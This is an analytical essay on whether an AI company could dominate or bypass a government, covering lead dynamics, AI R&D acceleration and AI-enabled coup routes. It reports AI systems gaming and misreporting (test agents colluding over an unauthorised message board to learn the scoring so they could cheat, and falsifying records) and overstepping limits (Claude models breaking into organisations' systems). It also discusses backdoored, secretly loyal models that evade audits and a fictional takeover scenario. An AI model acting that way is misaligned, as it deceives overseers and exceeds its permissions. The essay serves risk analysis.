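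The size of the lead depends heavily on when the rivals speed up. If the leader works at *s* times the old pace and its rivals at *r* times, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* + (*s* − *r*) × *t* after *t* months. The table starts from a three-month lead and gives later leads in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Rivals' pace | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
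| 10 times | Old pace throughout | 30 | 111 |
| 10 times | Old pace for 3 months, then 10 times | 30 | 30 |
| 10 times | 5 times from the same day | 18 | 63 |
| 10 times | 10 times from the same day | 3 | 3 |
| 2 times | Old pace throughout | 6 | 15 |
| 2 times | Old pace for 3 months, then 2 times | 6 | 6 |

In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating, so even rivals that followed the same path three months later would fall further behind. But progress would eventually stall, and those rivals would then catch up.

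Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, illustrates how much 30 months could matter. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that couldn't process photos. Two years later, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a messaging app. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A 30-month lead in AI might not qualify, because it is not the same as a lead in drones or factories.

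Cotra sees two ways the leading company could use its position. It could sell its best AI to the police and the army, which would then depend on a system that might be loyal to the company. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to design weapons. One remedy would be to keep several companies level with each other, but she notes that a tight race leaves less time to make AI safe. She prefers to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to check that they complied.

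If the rule on selling let rivals buy the leader's AI researcher on the day it started work, they would speed up at once, and in the best case the gap would stay at three months. Rivals would still need enough chips to run the AI researcher.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and estimates of the current speed-up are closer to twofold. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, without payment, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined benchmark score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their overall judgment that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise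 them. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

The headline estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

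Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

AI may also have contributed less to the speed-up than METR thinks. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These were a new kind of model, and a good idea from human researchers can also speed up progress. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

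Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported a much bigger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such reports can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Even if the staff are right, overall progress might be only twice as fast. If AI does half of a project instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole project takes half as long. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least nine-tenths of it.

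Code output is misleading for the same reason. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, but coding is only part of research. Using that figure and standard economic models, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled total output per researcher. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

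A controlled trial avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better model alone made the work 1.8 times faster, but this was a small pilot with one task.

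AI seems to handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than it does in practice. METR rates tasks by how long people take to finish them, and on its original test the length that leading models could manage doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's report on its own research, agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to customers.

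Naam uses this kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on tidy tests that overstate AI's abilities. He is right about the current gap, but OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March, so AI is improving quickly at messy work too.

At twice the old pace, a three-month lead would be worth six months, or less if rivals have sped up too, as OpenAI's figures suggest. A tenfold pace is much less certain. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. At Anthropic, AI still helps mostly by assisting people, who remain in charge of the research.

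### Why intelligence might not be enough

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They were among the cleverest people in the world and had helped build the bomb, but their petition never reached Truman.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. People have gained it from tools, knowledge and institutions without any change in their brains, and the two expect AI to be another such tool. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think human intelligence is not the main limit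 on either task.

Szilard could not have kept the bomb, because the army guarded it and paid everyone who worked on it, but a company would own what its AI invented until somebody took it away. Intelligence in large quantities can also earn money to buy chips, and it can break into other people's computers. So the objection is stronger against a single genius than against millions of them working for one owner.

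The evidence on judgment favours Narayanan and Kapoor for now. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and nobody can quickly check a political strategy. But superintelligence, by definition, would be far better than people at strategy. These results are therefore a reason to think it may take longer to arrive, but we can infer little from them about what would happen once it did.

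### Factories, laws and data centres

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that useful technology spreads slowly. In 1900, nearly 20 years after Thomas Edison's first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before the new motors paid off. Hospitals, banks and armies may be just as slow to hand important work to AI, particularly where mistakes can kill people.

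In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms made it go about three times further each year, and improvements after training added perhaps another factor of three. Together, these multiply to a gain of more than 30-fold a year. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to AI's.

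They also accept that progress would be fastest in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A company would therefore probably become far better than everyone else at hacking before it did at building weapons.

Slow adoption by other people is only partial protection, because the company can use its AI as soon as it finishes training it. Robots could eventually do the physical work too. *AI-enabled coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But mass production would require land, suppliers and big factories, and acquiring these would take time and attract attention.

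The company's dependence on the law would be harder to overcome. Its data centre can't be moved, and the company needs courts to recognise its ownership and others to supply the electricity. Superintelligence would make the building more valuable but no easier to defend. The company could copy the model abroad, since it is a file, but another government would control the chips needed to run it there. Better lawyers would help the company only while the government obeyed court rulings.

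The company's dependence on the law would stop protecting the government if officials could no longer enforce it, perhaps because their own computers ran on the company's AI, or if the company had armed machines that could defend its sites. Both would take time to arrange, and in the meantime a government that understood the danger could still cut off the company's electricity or arrest its executives.

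Superintelligence might even strengthen one of the old reasons companies had for not fighting governments. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that AI could become very good at running election campaigns and choosing political allies. A company whose AI was better at strategy than any human might get everything it wanted from an elected government and have no need to overthrow it.

### Escape velocity

The company would be vulnerable at first, so the outcome would depend on how quickly it grew compared with how quickly others reacted. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* describes this as a race, which the company wins if it reaches escape velocity before its opponents can unite against it.

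A made-up example shows why speed matters. Suppose a company starts with a hundredth of its opponents' combined power, which stays constant. If the company's power doubles every year, it needs more than six and a half years to catch up. If it doubles every three months, it needs 20 months. A coalition that takes two years to form would be in time in the first case but too late in the second.

The essay's historical cases come from war. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all won at first because they moved faster than their enemies could unite, and lost after their expansion slowed. The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies, but they joined forces against Germany, and both were at war with it by December 1941, 27 months after it invaded Poland. If AI research ran at ten times its old pace, a company would make as much progress in 27 months as once took more than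 22 years.

But the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war against Germany only after Germany had acted against them, not because they had recognised the threat in time. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded in June 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States that December. A company that attacked nobody and sold a very useful product would give its opponents much less reason to unite. The essay describes early signs of resistance to Anthropic, including a price war started by Meta, an alliance of large companies around open-weight models and disputes with the US government. It concludes that these opponents together are still stronger than Anthropic.

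Unlike the countries in those wars, a home government doesn't need to build a coalition. It already has courts and police, and it can act quickly once it has decided to. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways two days after announcing that he would. Its weakness is the time it takes to notice and decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that people and institutions don't speed up along with technology. If everything else moved ten times faster, it would be as if officials were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to 31 hours, and Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made in 24 hours would have been much riskier.

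AI advisers could help officials keep up, provided the government had AI about as good as the company's. But officials would still have to follow the legislative calendar and the notice periods the law requires before many official decisions.

According to the essay, a fast transition would make the United States dominant over other countries. One commenter replied that if any human institution became dominant, it would more likely be the developer than the government that "nominally controls" the territory where the developer is based. That control has been more than nominal so far, since the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

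## How could a company take a state by force?

A company with no soldiers could try to get machines to fight for it. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to do this. The company could supply the military with AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive. It could seize the military's automated weapons through a cyberattack. Or it could quickly build its own army of robots and drones. (They also describe a coup in which military AI openly obeys one leader, but that would mainly suit a head of state.)

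| | Secret loyalty | Cyberattack | Private army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of the military | Many weapons that work without soldiers | Many weapons that work without soldiers | None needed |
| Company's lead | Too large for outsiders to inspect its AI properly | Large in hacking | Large in weapons design and manufacturing |
| Factories and materials | The military's suppliers provide them | The military's suppliers provide them | The company needs its own |
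| What must stay unseen | The loyalty, perhaps for years | The preparations | The plan to make weapons, then the weapons |
| Weakest link | Hiding the loyalty in many different systems | Keeping control once soldiers notice | Building enough before the government steps in |

### How automated are armed forces?

Davidson knows of no arms maker that has used its own fighter planes to stage a coup, and on AXRP he gives two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. Militaries also buy from several suppliers, which would all have to join the plot. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed all the weapons, there would be no other suppliers to win over.

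Armed forces are still far from that point. Ukraine's government says it built more than two million drones in 2024, up from about 800,000 in 2023. People fly most of them, though some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken Russian positions and prisoners using only drones and ground robots, but its soldiers controlled the machines remotely. Both armies still need hundreds of thousands of troops. The war shows that cheap machines can help a smaller army hold off a larger one, but they have not conquered territory on that scale by themselves.

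The United States has moved more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years, but it reportedly delivered hundreds. A Pentagon directive from the same year permits autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A company that secretly controlled every autonomous weapon the United States had fielded by 2025 would still have faced about 1.3 million people on active duty.

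Davidson and his co-authors expect this to change quickly once AI can do military research, because a country that refused to automate would fear losing to one that did. A war would add to the pressure and leave less time for testing. But the government buys the weapons, so it decides how many can work without soldiers and whose AI controls them. It can use those decisions to make the first two routes in the table much harder.

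### Weapons with a secret loyalty

A chief executive who chose this route would have to start long before the military bought anything. Each model would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and years later the military might use one of them to design its drone software. Inspectors who tested only the finished weapons would miss the stage when the plot was easiest to catch.

The number of different systems is the main obstacle. Davidson expects an automated military to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in many kinds of equipment, rather than a million copies of one robot soldier. The company's AI would have to build the loyalty into enough of them without any contractor, officer or rival AI noticing.

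Suppose there are 100 such systems, and each hidden loyalty has a 5% chance of being discovered. If the company compromises all 100, the chance that none is discovered is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it compromises only ten, the chance is about 60%. A company planning a coup would therefore want to compromise as few systems as it needs. These figures are made up, and they assume that each discovery is independent. In practice, a new test that exposed one loyalty might expose them all.

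The company would also have to keep the secret for years. Davidson points out that somebody could invent a better test five years later and try it on a stored copy of an old model. So the company would have to keep old models and training records away from anyone who might examine them.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) is an early study of how hard such loyalties are to find. Researchers gave extra training to three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. The models usually behaved like ordinary assistants, but in certain narrow situations they encouraged users to take extreme, harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. Tests that examined only the models' answers rarely exposed this loyalty, and did only somewhat better when the tester knew which politician to look for. Checking the training data did reveal it.

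So a narrow loyalty can survive outside testing. But these models were small and only gave advice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce a broader loyalty, in which the model judges for itself when and how to act. A coup would probably need the broader kind, because nobody could plan for every situation in advance. Checking the training data is also a weaker defence against the company itself, which could hand over false data. The agenda warns that an attacker with access to the training process could corrupt the monitoring system too.

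*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, is more optimistic, because a secret loyalty benefits a particular person or group, which gives investigators something specific to look for. The chief executive would be an obvious suspect. The paper also cites a widely used model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This is probably Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's xAI. It displayed its searches, so within days of its release in July 2025 users noticed that it was looking up Musk's posts. A leading AI product can evidently favour its owner's views, although Grok 4 did so openly.

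The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the US executive branch has "every incentive" to catch AI that favours its developer, and that agencies such as the National Security Agency should test for it. The foundation is more worried about AI loyal to the president, which those agencies would have little reason to look for. But the government could fail to catch AI that favours its developer, however much it wants to, if only the developer's own AI is capable enough to inspect the developer's models.

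The chief executive would have a similar problem, since an AI that can fool every inspector might also be fooling its owner. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that even a one-in-20 chance of this should deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was less reassured, because he thinks companies may already be selling AI widely despite some risk that it has goals of its own, and he doubts that training it to be loyal to the boss would add much to that risk. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can hide goals of its own, because a large research effort could teach the AI to pass each test.

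### Taking over weapons through a cyberattack

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2018 that military testers had found serious security flaws in nearly all the weapons systems then under development. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a tank that needs a crew can at most disable the tank, and can't make the crew surround the White House. Autonomous weapons would be more useful to an attacker, who could disable some and command the rest.

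To stage a coup, the attacker would have to hack many weapons at once. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that if one company's AI designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry, it might reuse the same software in them, and a few flaws would then expose most of the force. The company would also need a large lead in hacking, or defenders could fix the flaws first.

Even then, the company might not keep control for long. Soldiers who saw their own drones attacking headquarters could shoot at them, jam their signals or stop refuelling them. The machines would also need ammunition and repairs. Until the military automates its depots and workshops too, the people who work there could refuse to provide them.

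The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how well AI agents can work together. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test, and each was supposed to be cut off from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board in about five days. About 700 joined the attack to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

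The agents organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have managed. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they checked. The way the agents worked together is strong evidence that AI can run a large cyberattack without a person directing it.

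The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence that a company could defeat a state. Hugging Face is a private firm, and the agents began with working login details they had found exposed on the internet. Many sensitive military networks are not connected to the internet. The agents' activity also fell sharply once many of their runs ended, which shows how much they depended on OpenAI's computers. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, whereas a company staging a coup would need agents that followed its orders.

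Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed a similar problem, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The company later found a fourth case, which its first automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

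Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all five Anthropic cases, the models were running without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. A chief executive could switch those off too, so the tests are a reasonable guide to what a company can do with its own models. They provide little evidence about whether it could hack a well-defended army and stay in control of the weapons.

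### Building a private army

Of the three routes, only this one could work against a military with no autonomous weapons. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which a company's AI takes over its research and then its physical work, and develops years' worth of new technology in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which disable the country's leaders and then patrol the capital.

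In this scenario, the factories would operate openly, and they could be legal and popular and make useful goods, since a plant that makes delivery drones can also make armed ones. The company would have to hide only its decision to make weapons, perhaps for just a few weeks. A government could therefore miss the danger if it watched only for weapons. Watching the factories would give it years to cut off their electricity and parts.

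At present the factories don't exist. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, 54% of them in China and about 6% in the United States. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots, which could in principle do a soldier's work, were shipped in 2025, most of them made by Chinese companies. If shipments doubled every year, annual output would first exceed the number of active-duty US military personnel in 2032.

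Elon Musk probably comes closest to having both the AI and the robots in this scenario. He controls an AI developer and runs Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. In April 2025 he said China's limits on magnet exports had affected Optimus production. A superintelligence might design a motor that didn't need those magnets, but somebody would still have to build the factory to make it.

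Small drones may be a better measure than humanoids, because they are much cheaper and easier to make. Ukraine more than doubled its drone output in a year of war, although it relied heavily on Chinese parts. A company with enough parts in stock could probably build a large number of drones before anyone reacted.

Ukraine has also shown that a small force can stay hidden inside a hostile country. On 1 June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation, its security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had secretly brought into Russia. The attack destroyed or damaged a number of bombers, but Russia's government and army kept working the next day, and Ukraine was no closer to running Russia.

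### Why part of an army might be enough

Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Three battalions of 800 soldiers would be about 0.2% of the US military's active force. Plotters can win with so few because most of the army waits to see who is winning. Davidson thinks a small part of an automated army could also be enough. If a tenth of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters, and the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the loyal tenth would meet no resistance from the other machines.

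Human soldiers might be less passive against robots, since they would have fewer qualms about shooting robots than about shooting comrades. A company's robots would also have no general to vouch for them when they attacked the government. The company could try to fake one, and *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a plotter could break into military communications to make victory look inevitable. That might confuse the army for a few hours, but it would become less convincing as officers began to meet in person.

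The United States would be particularly hard to capture by seizing the capital. If the president dies, 18 officials are in line to take over, and the 50 state governors command their states' National Guard troops unless the president calls those troops into federal service. A company would have to silence or deceive many of these people at once.

The company would also have to hold the country after seizing it. American troops took Baghdad three weeks after invading Iraq in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents, with about 170,000 soldiers there at the peak. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to civilians because it had become so unpopular. He thinks AI could replace people who refused to cooperate. But the United States has about 160 million workers, and replacing even the essential ones would take far more robots than seizing the capital. A new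 ruler would more likely force people to keep working, as dictators usually do, and would need enough loyal machines to watch and punish them.

### Kastner's scenario and the 2% to 20% estimates

The most detailed scenario of a takeover by a chief executive is Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in October 2025. It takes its timetable and the fictional company OpenBrain from the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

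In one fictional scenario, the AI company OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers by July 2027. Its chief executive fears that the government will soon nationalise the company or push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses him and keeps no logs. In August he uses a hunt for Chinese spies as a pretext to get oversight switched off, and the model makes its successors secretly loyal to him. The president then sets up a committee to supervise OpenBrain and takes away the chief executive's special access, but too late to stop him.

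In 2028 the government merges the country's AI projects into OpenBrain to stay ahead of China. Rival chief executives are suspicious and have their own AI inspect OpenBrain's AI, which passes. The Pentagon then asks OpenBrain's AI to help build autonomous weapons, and the AI leaves hidden weaknesses in them. OpenBrain's chief executive could now stage a military coup but doesn't need to. His AI has made him popular through social media, one of his allies wins the presidency, and he ends up running the country through the president.

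Kastner makes four assumptions: that developers can give AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check what goals it has, that one company is far ahead, and that its chief executive wants power. He admits the first two are in tension, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals can't easily know that it has the right ones. From the outside, an AI that served the chief executive would look the same as one that was using him. Kastner also believes a government that took the danger seriously could prevent such a plot, and more easily than it could prevent AI from developing its own goals.

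Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided AI itself doesn't take over. The group calls these figures guesses and gives no method. The range seems to reflect how much its members disagree rather than a margin of error. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of AI taking over would halve the figures, giving an overall chance of 1% to 10%. The group adds that the chance would be higher if it included takeovers by several people acting together.

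Davidson's own figure adds little support to these estimates. On AXRP he gave a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States but called the number "very made up". He got there by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%, and he counted coups by presidents as well as by companies. The figure is also not independent, since Kastner drew heavily on *AI-enabled coups* and Davidson gave him feedback. All these numbers show that some people who study the danger take it seriously, but not whether the real chance is nearer 1% or 20%.

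Some commenters on the scenario doubted that slanted social media and subtle sabotage could make anyone a dictator. One guessed that such methods might multiply a chief executive's chances by ten at most, from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. He didn't think TikTok could have used its influence to install a much more pro-Chinese American leader. But when others pointed out that *AI 2027* gives the AI wildly superhuman political skill by that stage, he agreed that the plan would probably work. Another commenter saw plenty of research on nudging large groups but none showing that AI could get particular people to do particular things. Whether the plan would work therefore depends mostly on the AI's political skill, which Kastner's scenario assumes without trying to prove.

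Another commenter worried that the AI might not stay loyal. If it can secretly pass its owner's goals to its successors, it could pass on different goals in the same way, so the owner would be teaching it the skill it would need for betrayal.

Kastner told the commenters that an earlier draft had ended in a military coup. He dropped that ending because he decided an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably put its owner in power by gentler means.

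## Could a company bypass a government without force?

The chief executive in Kastner's scenario ends up running the country without staging a coup. A real company might also get its way without force, by making the government depend on its AI, paying for election campaigns, changing voters' minds or moving beyond the government's reach. This would count as bypassing the government only if ministers could no longer enforce a decision the company opposed, however determined they were.

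### Depending on one company's AI

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Such a model could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

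A private company was therefore deciding which banks and power grid operators could fix their weaknesses first. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission spent weeks asking for access and didn't get it. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were making such decisions, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

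The US government also wanted Mythos, even after ruling against its supplier. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The National Security Agency used Mythos anyway, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. In late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let other agencies work around the label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

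But Anthropic didn't fully control who could use Mythos. When it planned to add about 70 organisations to the list, the White House objected. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that officials worried Anthropic had too little computing power to serve the newcomers without slowing down the government's own work. They also reported that a few unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

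In June, after weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was due to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The US government then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. American security firms still had access to Mythos after the order, but a European agency did not, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. European officials had complained about depending on a company, and the order showed that their access depended on the US government.

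Anthropic's exclusive position was also brief. Within about two weeks, OpenAI offered a less capable security model to thousands of vetted defenders. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months. In October it opened its most capable models to any security professionals who qualified. A head start of half a year let Anthropic choose whom to help first, which is far less power than being able to make a government obey. The same head start would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If research moved ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace, and the government might have no second supplier.

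Governments have long depended on contractors they distrusted. Britain's state-owned Post Office used data from Horizon, a faulty accounting system made by the Japanese firm Fujitsu, to prosecute hundreds of branch managers for thefts that had never happened. After the scandal broke, the Post Office kept paying Fujitsu to run Horizon because the replacement was years late. Fujitsu won more contracts because it was hard to replace, but it couldn't stop a public inquiry from questioning its executives or Parliament from overturning the convictions by law in 2024.

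AI could give a supplier more power than that. A government can keep flying a fighter jet until it needs spare parts, but a company can immediately shut off a model that runs in its own data centre. Carvalho warns that AI companies could launch the equivalent of "national strikes" against whole countries. A strike that cut off trains and electricity helped bring down Wolfgang Kapp in four days. A government that ran on one company's AI could lose more than those services, and might fall sooner.

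Governments have fairly ordinary remedies. They can insist on running a copy of the model on their own machines, so that the company can withhold updates but can't switch it off. They can also pay a second supplier and keep enough trained staff to do essential work by hand. These precautions cost money every year and look wasteful until a dispute arises, so governments may well skip them. Once the experienced staff have gone, rebuilding takes years. Europe shows how hard it is to catch up late. After the June order, its politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control, but the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

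### Starlink

Ukraine's dependence on Elon Musk for Starlink went beyond his refusal to provide coverage near Crimea in 2022. In October 2022 he said SpaceX could not keep paying for the service indefinitely, then changed his mind within days. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and added that he never would.

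Musk could overrule Ukraine's generals on where their drones could fly, and no Ukrainian court or police officer could make him change his mind. This fits the definition of a bypass better than anything Anthropic did with Mythos. Ukraine stayed sovereign in most other respects, and Musk couldn't choose its ministers or write its laws.

Ukraine's allies eased the problem of relying on SpaceX by becoming customers themselves. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, which gave SpaceX's home government a say in that service. Replacing Starlink would be much harder. Eutelsat, the main European alternative, had about 650 satellites in low orbit in 2025, while Starlink had more than 7,000.

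The US government also depends on SpaceX. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Donald Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He took this back the same evening. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. Neither man carried out his threat. The government could have used the law to take over the company, but it never came close to needing to, so the episode mostly shows that both sides expected to lose from a break.

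### Money in the 2026 elections

Two opposing networks of political committees spent AI money on the US elections of November 2026. Leading the Future supported light regulation, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supported stricter rules, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

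Their biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. Other totals range from $21.3 million, in Sledge's analysis of election filings, to more than $29 million, in Gautam Mukunda's column in The Star, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. The totals probably differ because they count different groups of donors.

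Opponents of regulation defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI safety law. Most of the AI money had gone to support Bores, while former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind Lasher. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

When NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* in November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, and two races were still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First had won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. These success rates are a poor measure of the money's effect, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks'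 direct spending had gone to close general-election races.

Money often failed in races that were hard to win. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Musk separately spent more than $445 million nationwide, about half of it in Texas. Democrats won nearly every statewide race there, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Even winning candidates could disappoint their donors. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported with over $2 million, became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

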